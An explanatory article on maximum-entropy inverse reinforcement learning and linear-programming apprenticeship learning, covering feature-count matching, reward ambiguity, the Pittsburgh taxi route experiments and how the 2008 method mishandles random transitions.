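# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning by linear programming: what each recovers from demonstrations

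## What do inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning start from, and what should they return?

Inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning both start from demonstrations, which are records of an agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning should return the reward that the agent was pursuing, and apprenticeship learning should return a way of behaving that does as well as the agent did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a numerical reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In these two problems, nobody has written the reward down, so the algorithm uses the demonstrations instead.

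The usual example is driving, which is much easier to demonstrate than to describe with a reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observed that a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and a mild preference for one lane over another. They said they could drive competently but could not state the weights in that trade-off. Engineers who need a reward function for such a task tend to adjust it by hand until the behaviour looks right.

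Two methods from 2008 remain standard baselines for this kind of learning. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced MaxEnt IRL, which returns an estimated reward and a randomised way of acting. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) introduced linear-programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), which returns a way of acting but no reward.

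Whether the missing reward is a defect depends on what the learner is for. In 1998, Stuart Russell defined the inverse problem as finding the reward itself, given measurements of the agent's behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment (reproduced in Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*). A learned reward is useful because it can be applied in new situations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, imagine a robot learning to cross a city quickly from example routes. If it learns a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a new route from a junction the expert never visited, where a copied action such as "turn right here" would give it no guidance. The reward is also useful when the robot's body differs from the expert's, because the expert's best behaviour may not be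 the robot's best.

Apprenticeship learning has a weaker goal than inverse reinforcement learning. Syed and colleagues state the goal as finding a policy whose value under the unknown true reward is at least that of the expert's policy. This policy need not resemble the expert's, and finding it doesn't require learning why the expert acted as they did.

### The setting and its vocabulary

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice using states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), a start distribution, a reward, and often a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Both 2008 methods assume that everything except the reward is known. The transition probabilities are easy to specify for a road map but hard to specify for a robot hand.

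A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stochastic if some action is random, and stationary if it depends only on the current state. A mixed policy draws one stationary policy at the start and follows it throughout. If an agent passes the same junction twenty times, a stochastic stationary policy draws a new action at each pass, while a mixed policy over deterministic ones draws once and then turns the same way every time. Syed and colleagues proved that every mixed policy has a stationary counterpart with the same value, so this difference does not matter for expected totals.

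A feature is a known numerical property of a state or action on which the reward may depend, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane. Syed and colleagues call features basis rewards. The central modelling assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of k features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w·φ(s),

where the features φ are known and the reward weights w are not. The feature counts of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of each feature along its path:

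μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Abbeel and Ng call these "feature expectations". Syed and Schapire use the same name in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, but say it is somewhat misleading because the quantity is a cumulative total, not an average.

The occupancy measure describes a policy's behaviour in more detail than the feature counts do. For each state and action, it gives the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. A feature's count is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the feature's value for that state and action. The occupancy measure therefore determines the feature counts, but different occupancy measures can give the same counts.

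How much the counts leave out depends on the features. With one feature per state-action pair, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features rules out no rewards. But the feature counts are then the occupancy measure, and, as Syed and colleagues note, the learner knows essentially nothing in advance about which policies are better. If the only feature is the reward itself, the problem becomes ordinary planning. Useful cases lie between these extremes, where the choice of features carries a good deal of prior knowledge about the task.

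In a small example, called the two-route example, an agent starts in cell A and can reach an exit through either three white cells or one red cell. Moves always succeed and there is no discounting. The two features count the white cells and the red cells on a path; A and the exit have neither colour. A path through white therefore has totals (3, 0), and a path through red has (0, 1). Of the ten demonstrations, nine go through white and one goes through red. The set-up does not specify whether the red cell is a hazard, a forbidden short cut or just an unpopular one.

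### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the main obstacle to recovering a reward and named it degeneracy: the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The simplest of these is zero everywhere, which gives every policy the same return and so makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ziebart et al. and Gammelli et al. both use this case to show that it is not enough to ask for a reward under which the demonstrator is optimal.

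Many possible weights remain even after excluding zero. Suppose all ten demonstrations in the two-route example had gone through white. The demonstrator is then optimal under any weights for which three white cells are worth at least one red cell (3w_white ≥ w_red). The weights (0, −1) satisfy this and describe someone who avoids red. So do (1, 0), for someone who likes white, and (−1, −10), for someone who dislikes walking and dislikes red far more. Even (1, 2) qualifies, although it makes a red cell worth twice a white one, because the white route has three cells and the red route has one. All four pairs of weights explain the choice at A, but they can lead to different choices elsewhere. Offered one white cell or one red cell on the way to some other exit, an agent with weights (1, 2) goes through red, while an agent with weights (0, −1) goes through white. The ambiguity therefore matters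 if the learned reward will be used in a new place.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the optimal choices in any MDP. Neither does adding the same constant to the reward of every state when the process runs forever with discounting, since every policy gains the same amount. The constant does matter in the two-route example, where an extra −1 per coloured cell lowers the total reward of the white route by 3 and that of the red route by 1.

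Ng and Russell added a tie-breaking rule that chooses the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives, which they could compute by linear programming. This produces one answer, but the rule comes from the analyst rather than the demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same task would not remove the need for such a rule, because the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch put it.

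### Why equal feature counts are enough for equal performance

Abbeel and Ng found a way round the ambiguity for anyone content with a good policy. Call a policy's expected total discounted reward its return. If the reward is linear in the features, then for every policy π, and for the demonstrator's policy π_E in particular,

return(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π),

so return(π) − return(π_E) = w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E)), which is zero for every w whenever μ(π) = μ(π_E).

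The weights come out of the expectation because they do not vary from step to step, so equal vectors of expected feature counts give equal expected returns for any weights. The converse also holds. If the returns are equal for every choice of weights, they are equal for weights that reward only one feature, so the expected counts of that feature must be equal. The same argument applies to each feature, so the whole vectors must agree.

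The argument relies on the feature list but not on the demonstrator's optimality. Abbeel and Ng say that it may help to picture the expert as optimal, but they do not require it. If the true reward has a part that the features miss, of size at most r in any state, two policies with identical feature counts can still differ in return by up to 2r/(1−γ). For example, a learner with no feature for cyclists can lose that full amount when it imitates a driver who watches for them.

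In practice the counts agree only approximately, so the size of the weights matters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the returns differ by at most the length of w times the distance between the two count vectors. If w has length at most 1 and the counts lie within ε of each other, the returns do too. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) objects that this guarantee holds only if the scaling of the features in the method matches their true scaling. For example, a mismatch of 0.01 in the collision count is negligible if the penalty for a collision is 1, but produces a loss of 5 if the penalty is 500 on the same scale. Exact matching would avoid this problem, since zero times any weight is zero, but no finite set of demonstrations makes it possible.

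Abbeel and Ng also gave an algorithm for finding a matching policy. In each round, it picks the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε, and a mixture of the collected policies then has feature counts within ε of the demonstrator's. The weights serve to guide the search, and Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

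In their driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the demonstrator was in collision about 12 per cent of the time and the learned policy about 13 per cent. This is the intended result, since the guarantee is only that the learner will closely match the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire concluded that a learner which matches counts will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". Doing better requires some knowledge beyond the demonstrations, such as which features are good and which are bad, and they developed LPAL from their attempt to use such knowledge.

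Matching the demonstrator's counts also leaves the policy undetermined. If the two-route example had a second corridor of three white cells beside the first, nine journeys in ten would still have to go through white, but any division of them between the two corridors would give the same totals. Similarly, an agent that always crosses three white cells has the same average count as one that crosses two or four with equal probability. Policies that differ only in cells they never reach from A, such as those around a second start B where no demonstration begins, also have identical counts. When the agent starts at A, policies with the same counts score equally under any linear reward, so a preference between them has to come from somewhere else. Ziebart and colleagues criticised the 2004 method on this point, noting that imperfect demonstrations can force a learner to mix policies and that many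 different mixtures then fit equally well.

### Estimating the counts from demonstrations

The demonstrator's true feature counts are expectations, but the learner sees only a sample, so it has to estimate them. It adds up each feature along each demonstrated path, with discounting if there is any, and averages over the m demonstrations. For the two-route example, this gives (9 × 3 + 1 × 0)/10 = 2.7 white cells and (9 × 0 + 1 × 1)/10 = 0.1 red cells. If paths have no natural end, the learner cuts them off once discounting makes the remainder negligible.

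Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expectation, says how many demonstrations suffice. If a feature's total along any path lies between 0 and C, the chance that its estimated count is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²/C²). With k features, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most k times larger. Setting this to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for m gives

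m ≥ (C²/2ε²) ln(2k/δ).

With C = 10, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and k = 22, the number of road features that Ziebart and colleagues used to describe taxi routes, the bound gives about 340 demonstrations. Doubling the number of features to 44 raises this only to about 375, because the bound grows with the logarithm of k. Halving the tolerated error ε while keeping k = 22 quadruples the number of demonstrations to roughly 1,360.

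For features between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, path totals lie between 0 and 10, and the theorem in Abbeel and Ng then requires nearly 30,000 demonstrations for the same k, ε and δ. A factor of 4 in the gap between the published bounds arises because Abbeel and Ng reserve half the permitted error for their algorithm. The remaining factor of 22 is k, and it arises because they measure the error in the counts by straight-line distance, which accumulates over features. Syed and Schapire instead control the largest error in any single feature. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the error in the return cannot exceed that largest error, and the factor of k disappears. Syed and Schapire believed that the same saving applied to the older algorithm, so the gap comes from the analysis rather than from the amount of data the methods need.

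Even so, a few dozen numbers are much easier to estimate than a whole policy. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region. Their learner approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A baseline that copied the expert's action where it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations, because it had to learn about each of the 16,384 cells separately.

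The bound assumes that the demonstrations are independent and that one demonstrator produced them all, following the same policy from the same start distribution. It covers only sampling error. A demonstrator who drives more carefully when watched will bias the estimate, no matter how many journeys the learner records.

Ten demonstrations are very few by this standard. In the two-route example, the same calculation places the true red count within about 0.47 of the observed 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, which does not rule out a demonstrator who takes the red cell half the time. The example treats the nine-in-ten share as exact, with feature counts of 2.7 and 0.1, to keep the arithmetic simple.

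## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning turn demonstrations into a reward and a policy?

MaxEnt IRL chooses the most random behavior that matches the demonstrated feature counts. In the two-route example with a second white corridor, this gives the three routes probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The same calculation also produces the reward weights.

Ziebart and colleagues formulate the problem using whole paths instead of policies. When every move succeeds, an agent's actions determine its path, so a probability for each path to the exit describes its behaviour completely. When transitions are random, the same actions can lead to different paths, and the method needs causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty of the agent's own actions.

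### Deriving the weights from the entropy problem

The Shannon entropy of a distribution over paths measures how unpredictable the path is:

H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ),

where the sum runs over every path ζ. It is zero when one path is certain and largest when all paths are equally likely. Write f(ζ) for the vector of feature totals along a path, and f̃ for the demonstrated feature counts, which are (2.7, 0.1) in the two-route example. MaxEnt IRL solves this problem:

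maximise H(P) subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

Maximising entropy avoids adding assumptions that the demonstrations do not support. If all the white journeys used the first corridor, the counts would still match, but the entropy would be 0.33 instead of 0.95, and the distribution would contain a preference between corridors that the features do not support. Gleave and Toyer (2022) also give a game-theoretic justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a forecaster incurs a penalty of −ln p when a path they gave probability p occurs, and an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those with matching counts. The maximum-entropy forecast minimises the worst-case expected penalty.

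The method of Lagrange multipliers deals with the constraints by adding each one to the objective with a multiplier in front. Here there is a vector θ for the feature counts and a single number λ for the total probability:

Λ = H(P) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(ζ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0, and therefore P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ).

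The partition function Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ)), a sum over all paths, absorbs λ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, only one distribution solves the problem, although more than one θ may produce it.

The quantity θ·f(ζ) has the form of a path's total reward, with θ in place of the demonstrator's unknown weights w. Two paths with the same reward have the same probability, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.72. The Lagrangian gives another reason to treat the multipliers θ as reward weights. For a fixed θ, maximising Λ means maximising expected reward plus entropy, so the solution describes an agent that pursues the reward θ·f(ζ) but also benefits from acting unpredictably. Because this resembles ordinary planning, Gleave and Toyer call interpreting θ as reward weights "(somewhat)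 justified".

MaxEnt IRL maximises the entropy of a distribution over trajectories and learns a single vector of reward weights. Gammelli and colleagues introduce it as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but the entropy they then maximise is that of the trajectory distribution. A different method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, produces a distribution over rewards.

### The same weights from maximum likelihood

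A statistician could reach the same weights without mentioning entropy. Suppose the demonstrator draws each path from the distribution exp(θ·f(ζ))/Z(θ), and look for the θ under which the observed paths are most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ),

because the feature totals of the demonstrated paths average to f̃. The derivative of ln Z(θ) is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ))/Z(θ), which is the model's expected feature count, so

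∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ|θ) f(ζ).

The gradient is the demonstrated counts minus the model's expected counts. If the demonstrator crosses more white cells than the model's expected count, a step along the gradient raises the weight on white. The steps end when the two sets of counts agree, as the constraint in the entropy problem requires. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal returns then applies too.

The two problems are duals. Substituting the exponential form into Λ gives ln Z(θ) − θ·f̃, which is −L(θ), so minimising over the multipliers maximises the likelihood. Researchers who model travel choices use the same fact. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025), a study of commuters in Tokyo, derives its route probabilities from an entropy problem and shows that the Lagrange multiplier coincides with the maximum-likelihood estimate.

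The second derivative of L is minus the covariance matrix of the feature totals, so L is concave and a gradient method cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. But L stays constant when a change in the weights adds the same reward to every path, so many weights can maximize L, and the method can end at any of them.

The two derivations rest on different premises. In the entropy argument, the exponential form follows from assuming nothing beyond the feature counts, whereas the likelihood argument starts from the assumption that the demonstrator behaves randomly according to that form. The second premise is more demanding, but as Gleave and Toyer point out, it also allows a non-linear reward, such as the output of a neural network, for which the feature-matching justification no longer holds. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, keeps the 2008 likelihood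 but replaces the weighted sum of features with a reward based on distances.

### The algorithm of 2008

The gradient requires the model's expected feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues compute them by sweeping backwards and then forwards through the network, as the forward-backward algorithm does for sequence models. Listing every path would be infeasible on a road map, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

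The backward pass gives each state s a partition value Z(s), which is the sum of exp(reward) over all ways of continuing from s to the exit. The exit has the value 1. For an action a that leads from s to s′,

Z(s, a) = exp(θ·φ(s)) Z(s′), and Z(s) = Σₐ Z(s, a).

In the two-route example, the last white cell has value exp(θ_white), the one before it has exp(2θ_white), and the first has exp(3θ_white). The red cell has value exp(θ_red). Cell A has no colour, so its value is the sum of the values of the two cells it leads to, exp(3θ_white) + exp(θ_red).

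The local action probabilities are P(a|s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s). MaxEnt IRL returns these as its policy, which is stochastic because every action that can lead to the exit has nonzero probability. Multiplying the local probabilities along a path recovers the path distribution. Each intermediate state's partition value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the product reduces to exp(θ·f(ζ)) divided by the start state's partition value.

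The forward pass turns the policy into visit frequencies. It puts probability 1 on the start state, moves that probability along the network one step at a time according to P(a|s), and adds up how much arrives in each state over all steps. Multiplying each state's visit frequency D(s) by its features and summing gives the expected feature counts. The weights then change by

θ ← θ + η(f̃ − Σ D(s) φ(s)),

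where the step size η is a small positive number. Both passes start again with the new weights, and the cycle repeats until the counts agree.

The backward pass closely resembles value iteration, the standard way to solve an MDP. If V(s) = ln Z(s), the recursion becomes V(s) = θ·φ(s) + ln Σ exp V(s′), which is the usual planning equation with a smooth function in place of the maximum over next states. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) identify the same recursion in recursive logit, a transport research model in which a traveller at each junction picks the road with the highest utility after random shocks are added. Under their assumptions, including deterministic moves and a destination that ends the trip, recursive logit and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are the same model, interpreted differently in each field.

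Loops complicate the calculation because they create infinitely many paths. Suppose a junction has two loops that return to it, each with a reward of −0.5. Each extra circuit multiplies the total weight of the paths by 2exp(−0.5), or about 1.21, so the sum over all paths grows without limit even though every circuit lowers the reward. Ziebart and colleagues note that this sum, the partition function, can diverge even when all rewards are negative. They add that it converges for the best-fitting reward weights if the demonstrations end after finitely many steps. The search may still pass through reward weights for which it diverges, and when all the reward weights are zero, any loop makes it diverge. Their algorithm avoids infinite sums by stopping the backward pass after a large fixed number of steps.

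### Fitting the two-route example

With all weights at zero and the agent at A, both routes have probability 0.5. The expected counts are 1.5 white cells and 0.5 red cells against the demonstrated 2.7 and 0.1, so the gradient is (1.2, −0.4). With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.12, −0.04). The next backward pass gives the first white cell a value of 1.43 and the red cell 0.96, which raises the probability of the white route to 0.60. The gradient shrinks to (0.90, −0.30), and the updates continue until the white route has probability 0.9.

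At that point,

exp(3θ_white)/exp(θ_red) = 0.9/0.1, so 3θ_white − θ_red = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

The fit determines only this equation. The two feature counts to match are not independent, because on either path the number of white cells plus three times the number of red cells is 3. Raising θ_white by 1 and θ_red by 3 therefore adds 3 to the reward of both paths and leaves their probabilities unchanged. The weights (θ_white, θ_red) = (0.73, 0), (0, −2.20) and (2, 3.80) fit the ten demonstrations equally well, even though the last pair makes a red cell worth nearly twice as much as a white one.

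Gradient ascent returns a single point on this line, which depends on where the search starts. Every gradient here is a multiple of (3, −1), so a search that starts at zero ends at about (0.66, −0.22), the point on the line closest to zero. A search that starts at (2, 2) ends at about (1.46, 2.18), where red has a large positive weight. A user who saw only the first result might conclude that the demonstrator dislikes red, but red's weight is negative there because the search started at zero.

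The value ln 9 also depends on the other routes in the network. With the second white corridor, the same nine journeys in ten give each white route a probability of 0.45, and the fitted difference falls to ln 4.5, or about 1.50. Two white routes now share the probability that one had before, so a smaller advantage over red is enough to fit each of them. That is reasonable if the second corridor is a real alternative, but if it is a duplicate, such as one road that a map records twice, the estimate has changed because of the map. Tran and colleagues describe a related problem in ordinary route-choice models, where routes that share roads are not independent alternatives and researchers have devised several corrections for the overlap.

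### When every demonstration avoids the red cell

If all ten demonstrations go through white, the demonstrated counts are (3, 0) and the average log-likelihood is −ln(1 + exp(−d)), where d = 3θ_white − θ_red. This rises towards zero as d increases but never reaches it, so no finite weights maximise the likelihood. The white route has probability 0.993 at d = 5 and 0.99995 at d = 10.

The entropy problem has a solution, which is to take the white route with certainty. But no finite multipliers can give the red route zero probability, because an exponential is never zero. Gleave and Toyer count the positive probability of every path as a strength of this family of models, since a demonstrator's occasional mistakes never give the data zero probability. It also means that the model can represent a demonstrator who never takes the red route only as a limit. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement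 Learning* (2022) expresses the same limit with a coefficient on the entropy term. The policy approaches a deterministic one as the coefficient goes to zero, and dividing the coefficient by ten has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying all the weights by ten.

In practice, gradient ascent on a computer returns a finite answer. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, d is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and about 13.8 after a million, so the size of the weights depends on how long the program ran.

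Limiting the size of the weights gives a definite answer again, but the answer depends on which measure of size is used. The table gives the best-fitting weights for the ten unanimous demonstrations under three common limits.

| Limit on the weights | θ_white | θ_red | Probability of the white route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares at most 1 | 0.95 | −0.32 | 0.959 |
| Sum of absolute values at most 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.953 |
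| Largest absolute value at most 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.982 |

All three give nearly the same behaviour at A, but they differ on whether a red cell is worse than a cell with no colour. The second limit, which is on total absolute weight, makes the two equally good, although the demonstrator avoided red ten times out of ten. The white route has three white cells, so a unit of weight on white separates the routes three times as much as a unit on red does. Under this limit, all the weight therefore goes on white, where it has the most effect.

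A regulariser, meaning a penalty on large weights, works in a similar way, and one version has a statistical justification. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result of Dudík and Schapire for counts that are known only approximately. If the model's counts need only lie within some tolerance of the demonstrated ones, the problem becomes maximum likelihood with a penalty on each weight's absolute value, in proportion to that feature's tolerance. Suppose both counts in the two-route example have a tolerance of 0.1. The most random behaviour that satisfies both constraints takes the red route once in thirty journeys, because taking it more often would exceed the tolerance on white. Only a binding constraint has a non-zero multiplier, so the weights are 1.12 for white and 0 for red. With a tolerance of 0.5 on white and 0.1 on red, the red constraint binds instead, and the weights are 0 for white and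 −2.20 for red. The first reward therefore depends only on white, and the second only penalises red. Hoeffding's inequality would suggest tolerances in proportion to each feature's range, such as 0.3 for white and 0.1 for red. Both constraints then bind, and the division of the weight between white and red is again undetermined.

In their experiments, Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies the weights by a factor at each step instead of adding to them. They report that its effect is similar to that of the absolute-value penalty.

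### Predicting the routes of Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on twelve weeks of GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the traces to a road map, cut them into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

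The MDP had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each way of passing from a segment to the next. Its 22 features recorded miles driven, broken down separately by road type, speed level and number of lanes, and the number of turns of five kinds, from straight on to hard left. Each trip had its own destination, where costs stopped, but all trips and drivers shared a single set of weights. For training, the researchers compared each demonstrated route with a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of every possible route, which was faster and excluded most loops.

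Each model received the origin and destination of a test trip and predicted the route. The simplest comparison model chose the fastest route according to expected travel times. Maximum margin planning, published by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich in 2006, fits road costs so that the demonstrated routes have a lower total cost than the alternatives by a clear margin, but it doesn't assign probabilities. The action-based model gives a turn a higher probability when the best route after it is better, so it randomizes over single actions rather than whole paths. The researchers tested that model twice, once with its most probable route and once with the lowest-cost route under its learned costs.

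| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest expected route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

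MaxEnt IRL came first on every measure, and the researchers report that its advantage was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. Out of 7,403 trips, it got at least 90 per cent of the distance right on about 730 more than the fastest route did, and on about 165 more than the best action-based method did. A good part of the improvement over travel times therefore comes from learning road costs at all, and a smaller part from the maximum-entropy model in particular.

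The gap in log probability looks larger. If the logarithms are natural, an average difference of 1.06 makes the drivers' routes about 2.9 times as probable under MaxEnt IRL as under the action-based model. It is unclear whether the average is over training routes, as in the paper's text, or withheld routes, as in the caption of its results table. If the evaluation also normalised over the restricted class of good routes, MaxEnt IRL may have scored higher partly because it spread its probability over fewer routes.

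A model of whole paths can also be used to predict a driver's destination. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a destination after part of a trip is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the partial route given that destination. The latter can be computed from the partition values. A driver who sets off westwards has probably not chosen a destination in the east, because an eastbound trip that began this way would have a low total reward. The researchers applied this method to trips that ended at one of five places around the city.

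All of these tests measure prediction. The true reward of a Pittsburgh taxi driver is unknown, so the study could not check its learned weights against it, and different weights can predict equally well. The features make some of this ambiguity unavoidable. If every segment has one road type and one speed level, the miles by road type and the miles by speed add up to the same total. Adding a cost of one unit per mile to every road type and subtracting it from every speed level would then leave the cost of every route, and every prediction, unchanged. The paper's chart of learned costs by road type, in which local roads have a higher time cost per mile than interstates, therefore depends in part on how the optimiser happened to divide the per-mile cost between road types and speed levels.

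That freedom is harmless for route planning, but other errors are not. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward that reproduces current routes may not give credible answers about a new toll or a road closure. A driver may appear to avoid a tolled road because of the price, because the road does not lead to the destination before a deadline, or because the GPS trace has a gap there, and a flexible reward can fit the data whichever explanation is true. Tran and colleagues argue that only interventions, or data from a simulation with known parameters, can show whether a method has recovered a reward.

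### Computing the model exactly

The Pittsburgh study trained on a restricted class of routes, which avoided a weakness in the algorithm it published. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved that the two-pass algorithm, in both its 2008 form and a 2010 revision, does not always compute the model's expected feature counts correctly. The counterexample has random transitions. Errors in these counts make the gradient wrong, so the search can settle on the wrong weights.

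The paper replaces the two passes with an exact calculation over all paths up to the length of the longest demonstration. For each state and step, a forward quantity sums the weights of all partial paths that arrive there, and a backward quantity sums the weights of all ways to continue. Their product, divided by the partition function, is the exact probability of being in that state at that step. Because paths may end at different times, the first version treats each length separately, and its running time grows with the square of the maximum length. A second version pads all paths to the same length by adding a dummy state that any path can enter without changing its reward and can never leave, so running time grows linearly with the maximum length. On small grid worlds, this made the program about 10 times faster with 16 cells and about 100 times faster with 64.

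The exact method was then tested on taxi data from Porto, Portugal, with 292,604 road segments, 14 features, 13,551 training trips and 5,808 test trips. It correctly predicted a median of 64.3 per cent of the distance, compared with 50.5 per cent for always taking the shortest route. The 2008 algorithm scored 31.4 per cent, only slightly above the 27.1 per cent of a MaxEnt model with random weights, so it had learned very little that was useful.

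Another measure from the same experiment suggests what went wrong. The median distance between the feature totals of the predicted and actual routes was 0.84 km for the exact method and 178 km for the 2008 algorithm, although no trip in the data was longer than 29 km. Each kilometre of road counts once in each of four groups of features, so a discrepancy of 178 km requires a predicted route of at least 60 km. Routes that long across one city must wander or go in circles, which the restricted class in Pittsburgh had excluded. The Porto result is therefore compatible with the model's good predictions in Pittsburgh, since the approximate algorithm may fail when nothing excludes loops.

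*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also tested its exact method on simulated problems with known rewards, including a taxi game with 500 states and deterministic moves from OpenAI Gym, a standard test collection. The learned reward became more accurate as the number of demonstrations grew. Different rewards can explain the same behavior, so the learned reward can't be judged by comparing it directly with the true one. It counts as accurate if planning with it loses little of the true reward.

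Training with exact summation took about eight hours on a 24-core machine for Porto, and a robot arm with continuous positions has no finite list of states to sum over. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the partition function as the main computational difficulty for large or continuous problems. Methods of its kind estimate it by drawing paths from another distribution q and averaging exp(reward)/q over them. This average equals the partition function in expectation. The estimate is good if q often produces the paths that contribute most to the partition function, so these methods usually improve q as the reward changes.

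The largest application to road networks so far, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), kept the structure of the 2008 calculation and aimed to reduce the computation it requires. It handled hundreds of millions of states and reports a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality at a global scale. Some of its speed came from a better initial guess for the backward pass, which repeatedly multiplies a list of partition values by the same matrix. A standard algorithm finds eigenvectors in the same way, so a good initial guess saves many rounds. In the study, stochastic policies were more robust than deterministic shortest-path planners but took much more computation. The paper's algorithm uses a planning horizon to set the balance between the two.

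## What changes when actions have random outcomes?

When actions have random outcomes, a model of the demonstrator has to distinguish what the demonstrator chose from what happened by chance. The 2008 version of MaxEnt IRL does this only approximately, and the approximation can make a cautious demonstrator appear to like very bad gambles. A 2010 version based on causal entropy removes this error and agrees with the original when outcomes are not random.

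### How the 2008 approximation treats luck

Ziebart and colleagues began in 2008 by imagining that chance settles everything in advance. A draw o fixes the next state that each action would lead to, in every state, before the agent moves. Given o, the MDP is deterministic, so the exponential formula applies, with a partition function Z(θ, o) that depends on the draw. The full path distribution averages over all draws, which is generally intractable. They therefore assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every draw. This leaves

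P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·f(ζ)) × Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) / Z(θ).

The weight of a path is its exponentiated reward times the probability of its transitions.

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure route worth 5 and a shortcut. The shortcut succeeds with probability 0.1, which is worth 10, and otherwise ends in a crash, which is worth −100. The three possible paths have these weights:

- sure route: exp(5) ≈ 148
- successful shortcut: 0.1 × exp(10) ≈ 2,203
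- crash: 0.9 × exp(−100) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴

The shortcut has 2,203/(2,203 + 148) of the total weight, so the agent takes it about 94 per cent of the time. The shortcut's expected value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. The agent would therefore average about −83 per trip, when it could get 5 every time.

The error is easier to see with the transition probability moved into the exponent. The successful shortcut has weight exp(10 + ln 0.1) = exp(7.7), as if the agent could choose to succeed by giving up 2.3 units of reward. Even with that penalty, success is better than the sure route, and the crash hardly matters. The path distribution gives a successful shortcut a probability of 0.94, although no policy can succeed on more than a tenth of trips. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, made this criticism of the older model, whose agent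 chooses the next state by accepting a log-probability penalty. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, similarly describes an agent that controls its surroundings as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true transition probabilities.

The assumption that the partition function is constant fails badly here, because Z(θ, o) is about 22,175 when the draw favours the shortcut and about 148 when it does not. Using the exact average over draws would also be unrealistic, because in each draw the agent acts as if it knew how the shortcut would turn out. The agent would take the shortcut on about 10 per cent of trips and almost never crash.

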